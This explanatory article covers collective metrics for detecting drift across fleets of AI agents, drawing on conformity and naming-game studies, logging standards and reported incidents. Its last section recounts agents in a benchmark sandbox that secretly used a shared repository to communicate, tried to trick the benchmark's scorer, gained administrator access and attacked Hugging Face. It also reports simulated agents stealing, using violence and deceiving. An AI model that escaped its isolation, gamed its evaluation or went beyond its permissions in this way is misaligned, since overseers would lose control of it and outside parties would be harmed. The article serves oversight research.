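# Monitoring populations of AI agents: collective metrics for detecting drift that single-agent tests miss

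## What it means to monitor a population of agents

Monitoring a population of AI agents means measuring what the agents do together and checking whether that changes over time. In most testing of AI systems, an evaluator gives tasks to a single agent and judges its outputs. Such tests remain necessary, but a hundred agents can each do well on them and still all make the same choice, or the same mistake, on the same day.

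Here, an agent is a language model with instructions, memory and tools that acts over several steps. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) gives the example of a language model connected to a web crawler and a database. When a user makes a request, the crawler gathers pages, the model decides which are relevant, the database stores those, and the model answers from what it finds there. The agent's behaviour can change because someone swaps the model, a tool works differently, or the web has changed. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) also lists changes in the agent's context, the text the model receives as input when it acts. An agent can therefore start to behave differently even if nobody has edited it.

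A fleet is all the agents that one operator runs. A population is all the agents whose behaviour someone considers together, whoever runs them. The difference matters because an operator can usually read only its own fleet's logs. The agents on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post, form a population that no single operator runs. Moltbook had about 2.6 million registered agents when Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied it in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*

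### A fleet of purchasing agents

Suppose a company runs 100 purchasing agents, one for each department. Each agent may buy from any of five approved suppliers, A to E. In the first month about 20 agents buy from each supplier. Six months later 80 agents buy from A, and five from each of the others. Nobody told them to do this, and every order went to an approved supplier at an acceptable price. But the company now depends on A, and if A's warehouse floods, 80 departments run short in the same week.

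A per-agent test is an evaluation or monitor that judges one agent's outputs without reference to the others. Here it might check that the supplier is on the approved list, that the price is within budget and that the agent's stated reason makes sense. All 100 agents pass in the first month and again six months later.

A collective metric is a number computed from many agents together that no single agent's record contains. The simplest one for this fleet is the share of agents that buy from the most popular supplier, which rose from 20% to 80%, though other metrics summarize the spread of orders better.

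Whether 80% is high depends on the baseline, the past or external values against which someone judges a metric. For the company, the baseline could be the first month's orders or a purchasing policy that no supplier should get more than 40% of the business. Researchers usually use an early part of the record. In *Agent Drift*, for instance, Rath (2026) used the first 20 interactions of each simulated workflow.

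*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report published in February 2025 by the Cooperative AI Foundation, drew attention to the general problem that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although those systems will soon interact. It sorts the resulting failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal get in each other's way), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should compete). The purchasing fleet fits better under what the report calls network effects, where a system can work as intended locally and still contribute to harm globally, because the fleet's agents aren't failing at anything. The report recommends monitoring whole networks as well as the systems inside them, and actively looking for correlated behaviour.

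### How agents come to act alike

The 80 agents could have arrived at supplier A by several routes, and some of those routes involve no communication at all.

The most obvious way agents influence one another is through messages. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had 24 GPT-4o agents agree on a name for an object, choosing from three names with no reward for any of them. The agents met in random pairs, where one proposed a name and the other took note of it. The group settled on a single name, but which name it was varied between runs. Tanaka attributes this to agents treating one another's arbitrary choices as evidence. In the purchasing fleet, one agent picks A arbitrarily and mentions it to a second, which treats the mention as a reason to pick A too.

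Seeing which opinions other agents hold can be enough to shift an agent's own. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), simulated agents given only this information tended to follow the majority. For some combinations of model and topic, the group stayed in a position opposite to the one it would have reached from an even split of opinions. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that the number of agents also matters. These results come from simulations with short prompts and simple choices, so they establish that the mechanism exists but are much weaker evidence of how often it operates in a working fleet.

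Memory makes the influence last. In the simulation by Helm and colleagues, five agents each began with the answers to a different part of a list of 50 questions and could learn the rest only by asking one another. They stored what they heard and used it later. If a fleet has one memory that every agent reads and writes, a single entry can replace many conversations. For example, if one agent notes in March that supplier A delivers fastest, the other 99 see that note whenever they look for a supplier.

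Shared tools can push every agent in the same direction at once. For example, if an update makes the supplier search tool sort its results alphabetically, all the agents may start to favour suppliers whose names come early in the alphabet. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* that position on the page strongly affects what shopping agents buy. In their mock online shop, which showed eight products in two rows, all three models tested favoured the top row.

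The last route is a shared base model, the underlying language model on which different agents run. Agents on one model start with the same leanings. Using several models may help less than hoped. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that the leading models learn from largely overlapping text, have similar architectures and go through related alignment procedures (the training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends). But the models in the mock shop did differ. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents also never chose some stapler brands.

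When Allouah and colleagues moved from a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash to the official release, market shares shifted substantially, and the model's preference flipped from the bottom row to the top. The agents had made each choice separately, without seeing one another's. These are 2025 models in a sandbox and the specific numbers will have aged, but a fleet that runs on a single model is open to the same kind of sudden shift at every update. Cutting off messages between agents would not fix a problem that comes from the model.

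### Three things called drift

The word "drift" causes a lot of confusion in this field because people use it for one agent changing, many agents changing independently, and a change in the agents' joint pattern of behavior.

The legal department's agent bought from B for months and now buys from D. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) defines an agent's drift in this sense as the distance in meaning between its answers in consecutive rounds. That is sensible to track for one agent, but the switch barely changes the fleet's totals.

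Now suppose many agents change supplier, each for its own reasons. One department needs faster delivery, another wants recycled paper. Over three months most of the 100 agents may switch, but about as many join each supplier as leave it, so each keeps about 20. Moltbook looked somewhat like this. Li and colleagues represented the meaning of each post as a list of numbers, averaged these for each day, and found that the average barely moved after the site's early burst of growth. Individual posts stayed quite different from one another, and phrases kept coming into use and dropping out. The agents hardly adapted to those they interacted with. This is observational evidence from a live platform, so it is a useful check on the simulations. It shows that putting a very large number of agents in contact does not by itself make them converge.

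Background change of this kind is probably normal, so a monitor that raised an alarm whenever agents changed would do so almost constantly. Bridgeford and Helm built 99 agents on one small model, each imitating a member of the US Congress using that person's tweets, and compared their answers at intervals from 2018 to 2024. The answers changed on public health, as one would expect in those years. They also changed on sweets and chocolate, a topic included as a control, although the test was somewhat prone to false positives in this set-up.

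Collective drift is a lasting change in the joint behaviour of a population, whether or not any agent breaks a rule. The move from 20 agents to 80 at supplier A is an example, but a one-week rush to A because supplier E ran out of stock is not, since it doesn't last. The definition doesn't specify a cause, so messages, a note in shared memory, a model update and a price cut at A can all produce collective drift.

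A population of agents can drift even when each agent, viewed alone, behaves as before. Suppose 100 purchasing agents each place one order a week, rotating through five suppliers. At first the rotations are staggered, so each supplier gets about 20 orders a week. Then the agents synchronize, and all 100 buy from supplier A in the first week, supplier B in the second, and so on. Over five weeks, each agent still uses every supplier once and the fleet's totals are unchanged, but each supplier now gets 100 orders in one week and none for the next four. To catch this, the operator has to compare different agents in the same week.

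Tracking only individual drift can also mislead in the other direction. Agents that have all settled on A show no individual drift, so the fleet will look stable to an operator who tracks nothing else. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* gives the same warning about beliefs, that a group can converge on something false while each agent drifts little.

Papers use "drift" in different senses, so readers need to check which one applies. Rath defines "agent drift" as progressive degradation, so the change is bad by definition, and combines departures from the task, breakdowns in coordination and unplanned strategies in a single index. All of the paper's figures come from simulation. Tanaka borrows the word from population genetics, where it means change that accumulates by chance. Bridgeford and Helm are the most careful, because they test separately for change in an agent and change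 in a group.

### Where the approach comes from

Very little of the statistics is new. Factories have used control charts since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart developed them. A control chart plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when a point falls outside limits calculated from a period when production was running well. Statisticians later studied how to detect a shift quickly without too many false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects the monitoring of deployed language models to that work, which it traces to a 1954 paper by Page. Engineers who run classifiers, such as programs that sort loan applications or flag suspect payments, similarly check whether incoming data still resemble the training data and whether accuracy is holding up.

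Ecologists have measures of diversity that account for both the number of species and how evenly they occur. A wood with five species of tree is not very diverse if 96 of every 100 trees are oaks. The same measures apply to suppliers in place of species.

The concern about many fast, similar actors comes from financial supervision. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. According to Hammond and colleagues, later research concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. They add that instability can arise when traders with similar strategies respond to the same signal, and that the problem could grow if a handful of AI models make the decisions for a vast number of agents. Exchanges now track traders' collective behavior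 through prices and automatically halt trading when prices move too sharply.

None of these fits agents perfectly. A basic control chart assumes that the process should stay the same, but agents are often supposed to learn. A classifier's operator can eventually find out which payments were fraudulent, but no later fact will show that the legal department's order from A was the wrong one.

### A changed number is not a verdict

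A collective change may be good, bad or neutral. If 80 agents buy from A because A has cut its prices and delivers on time, the agents are doing their job, and the company may decide that the savings are worth the dependence. If they buy from A because a tool now lists it first, the company takes on a risk for no benefit. If A and B are two trading names of one wholesaler, a move from B to A makes no practical difference. The metric could take the same value in all three cases. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that systematic distortions in what agents buy can even leave consumers better off, after accounting for the agents' mistakes.

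A stable metric doesn't necessarily mean that a population is healthy. Helm and colleagues ran their question-and-answer simulation with two kinds of memory. When agents kept the first answer they learned, the measure of the group's overall state soon stopped changing, but accuracy on questions whose answers changed over time fell to about 20%, no better than chance. When agents replaced old answers with newer ones, the group kept shifting and was considerably more accurate. A control chart with fixed limits repeatedly raised alarms about this second group, even though it was the healthy one. Whatever the metric, I think a person has to examine what changed and why, and decide whether the change is acceptable.

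### The order of the work

Each stage of monitoring depends on the one before it. The company first records which agent ordered from which supplier and when, which version of the model the agent ran on, and which messages, notes and search results it had seen. The company cannot reconstruct most of this later. It then uses the records to compute the leading supplier's share and any other collective metrics that suit the fleet. Next, it tests whether a difference between two periods is larger than 100 agents would produce through ordinary variation. Finally, it sets alarms at levels that someone has time to respond to.

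When an alarm proves to be real, the company tries to reproduce the behavior that triggered it by running a copy of the fleet several times from the same starting point, with and without the suspected cause, such as the alphabetical list. The last step is an audit, in which someone who didn't build the monitor checks that it works, for example by deliberately steering a test fleet towards one supplier to see whether the alarm goes off.

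## Why tests of single agents miss failures of the population

A company that tests its purchasing agents one at a time learns how often each makes a mistake and which supplier each prefers when it starts with an empty memory. Multiplying those results by 100 misrepresents a fleet of 100 agents if their mistakes share a cause and so happen together, if the agents influence one another until the group develops a preference its members didn't have when tested alone, or if an agent behaves differently among agents unlike itself. The effect of shared causes follows from arithmetic. The evidence for influence comes from simulations by academic groups, and the evidence on mixed populations comes mostly from one company's simulation.

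### Mistakes that arrive together

Suppose N agents each place one order a day, and each order is wrong with probability p. Let $X_i$ be 1 if agent i's order is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $S = \sum_i X_i$ be the number of wrong orders that day. The average of S is Np even if the agents' errors depend on one another, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

The spread around that average is another matter. Each $X_i$ has variance p(1 − p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus one covariance for every ordered pair of agents, and there are N(N − 1) such pairs. Let r be the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Each covariance is then rp(1 − p), so

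$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = Np(1-p) + N(N-1)\,r\,p(1-p) = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)r].$$

If 100 agents each handle one order a day with an error rate of 5%, the mean is 5 wrong orders a day for any correlation r between their errors. At r = 0, the variance is 4.75 and the standard deviation is about 2.2, so nearly all days have fewer than ten errors. At r = 0.3, the variance is 30.7 times as large, about 146, and the standard deviation is about 12.

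Since there can't be fewer than zero errors, a standard deviation of 12 around a mean of 5 means that there are few or no errors on most days and a great many on some. For example, suppose that the price database is out of date on 15% of days, and on those days each agent has a one-in-three chance of ordering wrongly, so about 33 orders go wrong. On all other days, no agent makes a mistake. Each agent still has an error rate of 5%, and the correlation between any two agents is about 0.3. This fleet makes 20 or more mistakes on about one day in seven, whereas a fleet of independent agents with the same error rate would do so on about one day in ten million.

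Someone who tests a single agent from either fleet for a year will find an error rate of about 5%. A longer test only makes the 5% more precise. If the tester ran every agent on the same days and compared the dates of the errors, the difference would be obvious, but a per-agent test leaves out exactly that comparison. (How to estimate r from logs comes later, with the other measures of shared error.)

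When agents' errors are correlated, adding agents barely reduces the variation in the share that fail. With r = 0.3, the standard deviation of that share falls from 12.1% in a fleet of 100 to 11.9% in a fleet of 10,000, compared with a fall from 2.2% to 0.2% if errors are independent. The failing share in the correlated fleet of 100 varies about as much as it would in a fleet of three independent agents.

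The same dependence weakens cross-checking, which many operators count on. If three independent agents review an order, all three get it wrong once in 8,000 times. In the fleet with the faulty price database, all three get it wrong once in 180 times.

Correlations far below 0.3 matter too. In a fleet of 100, r = 0.01 nearly doubles the variance. The value 0.3 is only an illustration, and the formula does not determine what r is in a working fleet. If correlations differ between pairs of agents, the formula still holds with r as the average over pairs, as long as the agents have equal error rates.

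### Preferences that appear only in groups

Shared causes leave the average where it was. Once agents influence one another, the average can move as well.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) uses a naming game, a standard model of how conventions form, to study groups of LLM agents. The simulation repeatedly pairs two agents at random. Each picks a name from a list without knowing the other's pick, and both score points if the picks match. Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters always settled on one letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four models.

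Some letters won much more often than others. This happened even with two of the models, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose agents showed no significant preference for any letter before they played.

To find where the groups' preference came from, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. In one set of data, agents' first choices were statistically even between the two. After the first encounter, agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time if it had matched and switched 97.3% of the time if it hadn't. The letters were interchangeable up to this point, but not by the third encounter. After one particular sequence of two mismatches, agents chose M 85% of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. If agents had treated the letters alike, the two figures would have been the same. The model's bias showed only in agents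 with a certain history, so a test that starts every agent afresh misses it.

The same three researchers, joined by Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, then varied the number of agents in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (*PNAS*, August 2026). In this version, agents choose between only two words. Each agent gains 100 points for a match and loses 50 for a mismatch. It remembers its last five encounters, including its own word, its partner's and the points. The prompt describes a two-player game and instructs the model to predict Player 1's next move. It doesn't mention a wider group, so no agent has any reason to aim for agreement across the population.

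The researchers used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B) and eleven word pairs with social meaning, such as man and woman. All the agents in a group ran on the same model.

Running a language model for every move in a group of thousands would take too much computation. But with two words and up to five remembered encounters, an agent's memory can take only 1,365 forms. Flint and colleagues made a table of each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, and the simulated agents drew their moves from it. In the checks described in the October 2025 preprint, the table differed significantly from the model's actual choices for four of the 64 memories tested with Phi-4, when chance alone would produce about three. Group results from the table also closely matched those from groups that ran the model live, though each data point had only 20 to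 50 live runs.

In groups of 24, interaction changed preferences in three ways, and both GPT-4o and Llama showed all of them:

- Agents choosing between American and Mexican leaned towards Mexican at the start, and the groups settled on it more often than that leaning would suggest.
- Between White and African, fresh agents had no preference, but the groups favoured African.
- Between straight and gay, fresh agents leaned towards straight, and the groups tended to settle on gay.

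In a simpler naming game, where each agent's bias is fixed regardless of its memory, only the first of these happens. The direction also depended on the model. Fresh agents on all four models had almost the same leanings between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

#### The critical group size

When GPT-4o agents chose between White and African, the probability that the group settled on African rose with group size, from 0.599 with three agents to 0.720 with ten, 0.981 with 100 and 1.00 with 1,000. (The preprint gave 0.626 for three agents and the same values for the rest.) A tester who ran 20 trials with ten agents would almost certainly see each word win at least once and conclude that either could win, although a group of 1,000 would almost always settle on African.

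The critical group size is the number of agents above which every run that reaches agreement agrees on the same word. It was two for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Group size can also change which word wins. Llama groups of five or fewer followed their members' leaning towards "straight", and the reversal to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. Testing one agent, or groups of only one size, could not have revealed these thresholds.

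This may also explain why Tanaka's 24 GPT-4o agents settled on different names in different runs, as a group below its critical size would. The comparison is loose because Tanaka's agents had three names and no rewards.

Luck accounts for the difference between small and large groups. In a group of three, one early match can fill most of the group's memory with a single word, and the others soon follow. In a group of 1,000, early matches on one word roughly offset early matches on the other, and what remains is the slight tilt in how the model responds to its memories. Over many encounters that tilt decides the result. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of an infinitely large group with what physicists call a mean-field equation:

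$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j \;-\; x_k.$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k. The last term is the rate at which agents leave that state, since each encounter rewrites their memory. The sum is the rate at which agents enter it. Agents with memory i meet agents with memory j at a rate of $x_i x_j$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that the encounter turns memory i into memory k. The equation contains no randomness, so the starting shares determine the final shares in an infinite group.

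For most combinations, a group can only end in full agreement on one word or the other. The preprint reports that both outcomes are stable for GPT-4o choosing between White and African, meaning that a group pushed slightly away from either would return to it. Large groups end on African because their agents all begin with empty memories, which puts the group on African's side of the divide between the two outcomes. So 1,000 identical agents whose memories were already full of White would probably keep using it. For an operator, a fleet's starting memories can therefore matter as much as the model it runs on. Large Llama groups choosing between old and young, or between less and more, however, kept using both words instead of agreeing on one.

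#### When agents see the whole group

Agents in the naming game see only their own partners. De Marzo and colleagues studied the opposite arrangement, in which each agent sees what everyone else currently thinks. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, they found that one curve fitted nearly all the agents' choices. The probability of picking the first opinion is

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\{1 + \tanh[\beta(m+h)]\},$$

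where m is the first opinion's lead over the second as a share of the group, h is the agent's own leaning, and β is how strongly it follows the majority. A test of an isolated agent can pick up a leaning, but nothing in it reveals β. The groups described earlier, which stayed stuck on the side their members would not have chosen, are those with a large β and a small h. With Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in that range.

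A group of agents can keep a new opinion after the agents that caused the change are gone. In one simulation, researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50, waited until the majority changed sides, and then removed the 35. The group kept the new opinion, but a tester who examined the remaining 50 one by one would find the same model with the same instructions as before. With a different pair of opinions, renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 fixed agents had no lasting effect.

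Larger groups aren't always more uniform. Flint and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that could see the whole population stopped reaching agreement once the population exceeded a certain size. Whether larger groups agree more or less seems to depend on who can see whom, so an operator can't reuse a threshold from one communication pattern for another.

### Agents in mixed company

All of these groups consisted of copies of one model. But a company's purchasing agents deal with suppliers' sales agents, which may run on other models under other instructions. The best-known experiment on mixed populations comes from Emergence AI, a US company that builds agent systems for businesses. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents that lived there for up to 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools, including ones for punching,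 stealing and arson. The rules prohibited all three, as well as deception and hoarding.

Every town had the same ten roles. In each of four towns, all the agents ran on one model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town had two agents on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini.

Claude agents committed no recorded violence, theft or arson in the Claude-only town, but they committed violence and theft in the mixed town. Emergence AI calls this "normative drift" and suggests in its blog post *EMERGENCE WORLD* that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

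This result is based on only three violations in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents in the mixed town. One of those agents, Kade, committed all three. Kade was instructed to take the risks other agents avoid, but the Kade in the Claude-only town had the same instructions and broke none of these rules, so the role alone doesn't explain the difference. Still, if the two Kades were equally active and the agents around them made no difference, all three violations would occur in the mixed town by chance one time in eight. That calculation treats the violations as independent, and the probability is higher if one violation by an agent makes another more likely.

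The Grok agents changed much more. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in the Grok-only town and 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute this difference to the restraint of the other agents in the mixed town. That may be right, but Grok agents filled all ten roles in the Grok-only town and only three in the mixed one. Some of the other seven roles encouraged misconduct, such as a "conflict mediator" whose instructions recommend physical confrontations. The Grok-only town also lasted only about four days, because all its agents died.

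The claim that Claude agents kept the rules among copies of themselves and broke them in mixed company holds for violence and theft, but the little evidence on deception suggests the opposite. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against the town's accounts and confirmed 18 cases of deception in the Claude-only town, more than in any other town. In nearly all of them, an agent begged for credits and falsely said it had none. None of the 12 confirmed cases in the mixed town came from a Claude agent.

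The towns also gave agents a reason to misbehave. Each agent had a need called Influence, and its prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, while noting that violence was a crime. Results under that pressure may not generalize well to agents doing routine work, such as ordering office supplies.

This is a vendor's study with few runs. Emergence AI says it ran each set-up several times and the broad pattern held, but the published figures come from one run per town. The blog reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, and the paper reports 237. Emergence AI disclaims causal conclusions about the models in both documents. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, was less cautious in remarks reported by Verdict, a business news site. He argued that no amount of model-level guardrails would keep such systems predictable, and recommended a separate safety layer based on formal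 verification, which the company promotes.

The hypothesis that agents behave differently in a mixed population is reasonable, but the evidence for it is still thin. It is plausible because an agent's behavior depends on its input. The tester chooses that input in a test, but in a mixed population much of it comes from agents the tester has never seen. A more convincing experiment would replace one agent in an otherwise uniform town, keep its role fixed and repeat the run many times. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect, as the section on reproducing failures discusses.

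### How far the naming game reaches

Flint and colleagues limited the game to a choice between two words so that they could isolate the effect of group size. Agents deployed by a company usually have more information to act on. A purchasing agent, for example, also has prices, delivery times and a budget. If supplier A costs 20% more than supplier B, a slight bias in how the model reads its own history probably won't matter. The effect is more plausible when the options are nearly equal, such as two suppliers with the same price or two file formats that both work.

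The agents in the study were also identical, and any agent could meet any other. In a company, the legal department's agent may exchange messages every day with finance but never with the warehouse. Separate clusters might then settle on different choices, even though the total across the fleet would look balanced. The researchers suggest studying populations that mix different models and more realistic networks next.

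All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Which word won, and at what population size, already varied among the four, so there's no good reason to expect their thresholds to hold for a current model. An operator can still use the mechanism from this work and its advice to test several population sizes.

Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" in their title to mean a gap between what individual agents prefer and what the group settles on, which they explicitly distinguish from a conflict with human values. Their study shows that a test of fresh agents can predict the group's choice badly, or even predict the opposite of what the group chooses. Whether the group's choice does damage depends on what the agents are choosing, and agreeing on African over White, for example, harms nobody.

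The researchers addressed some of these worries with further runs. In a conversational variant, agents also gave short reasons for their choices, and these reasons became part of the memory of the encounter. Groups still developed preferences that their members lacked, and the preferences still grew stronger with group size. Because these runs needed far more resources, they covered fewer group sizes, and the researchers say the reversal needs more testing. The main effects also held when rewards and penalties were equal, and across different memory lengths and amounts of randomness in the model's output. The result is therefore less likely to be an accident of one prompt, but it still comes from a game. In a university announcement by Quadir, senior author Andrea Baronchelli concluded that testing one group size isn't enough either, because behaviour can change in kind as the group grows.

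Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised a different objection in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They argued that the models in the 2025 study may simply have recognized the game from research papers in their training data. They described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled any known theory. Most of the models identified a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer predicted that the whole group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation code narrows an agent's list of words after each match, which would make convergence trivial. The 2026 study's published equations contain no such step, and an agent with a full memory only loses its oldest encounter.

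*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original team, mainly argues that a shared memory of the literature is a poor explanation for the collective bias, because the bias varies in strength and direction from model to model. That seems right about the bias, though memory could still explain why groups converge. A model that recognizes a coordination game has learned that agreement is rewarded, but not whether to agree on Q or M.

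The reason agents converge matters less for monitoring a fleet than it does for social science. If 80 agents converge on supplier A because their model was trained on text about coordination games, the company still depends on A. But Barrie and Törnberg raise a fair doubt about whether the result generalizes, since agents that converge because they recognize a textbook game might not do so in a task that looks nothing like one. On Moltbook, where millions of agents post without any such game, they did not become more alike.

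### What per-agent tests can still catch

Per-agent tests are still the right way to check for actions that are wrong on their own, such as an order to an unapproved supplier or one over budget. They also measure the error rate p, and halving p halves the average number of mistakes, however correlated the agents' mistakes are.

Even the failures in the mixed town were visible in individual agents' logs. Each of the 237 violations was a tool call by one agent, and two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, made 216 of them. A monitor that read each agent's live actions separately would have flagged those two without a collective metric. But tests that a developer runs before the agents interact can miss such behaviour.

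Better per-agent tests could also give some warning of convergence. The table behind the naming-game simulations came entirely from questioning single agents, each with a different history in its memory. De Marzo and colleagues likewise fitted their curve to individual choices and used it to predict which groups would stay stuck. Simulations that started from a misaligned majority largely confirmed the predictions. An operator can do something similar by telling one purchasing agent that 80 of the 100 other agents buy from A and measuring how much its choice shifts.

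Each extra encounter an agent remembers roughly quadruples the number of histories to test, and nobody can list every note an agent might find in a shared memory. To forecast the fleet's behavior from one agent's responses, the operator also needs to know how many agents there are and which agents communicate with each other.

And no test of one agent can measure the correlation between two.

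## What to record across a fleet

To find out whether two purchasing agents make their mistakes on the same days, the company needs records from both agents with comparable dates. Engineers usually design agent logs to explain why one agent failed at one task, so the logs often leave out information needed to compare agents.

### The fields

Each time an agent makes a choice or uses a tool, the company should store a short record with the agent's identifier and these fields:

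| Field | Example | What the company can't compute without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt version | Model release, version of the instructions, tools enabled | The share of orders that depend on one model, and whether agents on the same version err together more often |
| Task type | Routine order, office paper | The leading supplier's share among similar orders |
| Option chosen and options available | A, from a list showing A, B and D | How concentrated the choices are, given what the agents could choose |
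| Whose output the agent read | Note 412, by the finance agent | Who can influence whom, and how fast a choice spreads |
| Shared resources touched | Supplier search (read), shared memory (write) | How many agents rely on one resource or write to it |
| Time, on one clock | 09:14:07 UTC | The correlation between agents' errors, and who changed first |

Error metrics also need the outcome of each order, which the company may learn only weeks later.

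The record should include the task type, because a change in the mix of work can look like a change in the agents' preferences. Suppose only supplier A sells paper, and A gets 20% of all other orders. If paper makes up 10 of every 100 orders, A's share is 28%. If it makes up 50, A's share is 60%, although no agent has changed its preferences. The record should also include the available options, because the company can't infer its agents' preferences from a week in which only A has stock. It should list them in the order shown to the agents, because position on the page swayed the agents in the mock shop.

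The version field should cover the whole configuration, including any safeguards. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants investigators of agent misbehaviour to establish which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active.

Most companies will find it hardest to record whose output an agent read. An agent that opens a note in shared memory may see only the text, so the memory has to store the writer's identifier with each note. The record shows only that one agent could have influenced another, because an agent may read a note and ignore it. But without the record, the company can't tell whether 80 agents copied one another or all used the same re-sorted supplier list.

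A five-minute difference between two agents' clocks is harmless in weekly totals, but it can make a reply appear to come before the question if the agents answer one another within seconds.

The company can set up the recording in five steps:

1. Draw the network it believes it has: every agent, every resource that more than one agent can reach, and who may read, write or send messages where.
2. Give each agent its own identifier and its own login for every shared resource.
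3. Record each action twice, at the agent and at the shared resource, in a store that no agent can alter.
4. Have one agent write a harmless marked note and another read it, then check that someone can recover the whole path from the records alone.
5. Every week, list the pairs of agents in which one read something the other wrote, and look for pairs that aren't in the drawing.

### What tracing standards cover

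OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names and formats for the records software produces about itself. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation and its start and end times. A trace joins the spans that belong to one request. For AI agents, OpenTelemetry defines fields for the agent's identifier, name, version and conversation. According to OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, it also defines a field for the requested model. Version and time therefore already have standard fields. Task types and available options depend on the business, so the company will probably have to define those itself.

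The bigger gap is that OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists span types for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool, but none for one agent reading what another wrote. A company could log the reading as a tool call and add the writer's identifier as a custom attribute. Each trace also follows a single request, so a note written in March and an order it influences in June belong to different traces. OpenTelemetry lets a span link to a span in another trace, but someone would have to build a way to use this, such as storing in each note the identifier of the span that wrote it.

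The agent conventions still have the status "Development", and they specify that existing integrations on an older version should not switch by default. Two agents in one fleet may therefore use different names for the same field. The conversation identifier is also recorded inconsistently, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* calls for it only when it is readily available.

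According to the ticket *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans* from Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, developers had used undocumented prefixes to mark which calls belonged together. Every dashboard had to decode these prefixes and rebuild the grouping itself, and no existing tool could yet read the newest one. These calls came from an agent and its own sub-agents, which should be much easier to connect than two agents that share only a memory.

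Operators also have to turn on logging of prompts and answers, as the database company Greptime (2026) points out. With the default settings, operators may know that two agents exchanged messages but not what the messages contained.

### A network that nobody designed

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark named ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the other agents and the internet. But the sandboxes fetched software packages from one internal repository, and agents found that they could leave messages there.

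Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents seem to have aimed mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could trick it. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but used its models for free in their analysis.

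This was an evaluation environment, not a customer deployment. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards, most of the agents involved ran on a research model it never meant to release, and many of the tasks were impossible. The network design included no links between agents. Once agents could read and write in the same place, any two of the 1,200 could exchange messages, for 719,400 possible pairs.

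#### The signs beforehand

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent first wrote a file to the repository on 20 April, and the first message appeared on 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent use the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

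Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the repository and it went down. Responders found that someone had gained administrator access, and they took the repository offline. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July with a rebuilt repository. Agents set up a new board the next day, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI had another internal alarm on 19 July, and its staff linked the breach to their own agents the next day.

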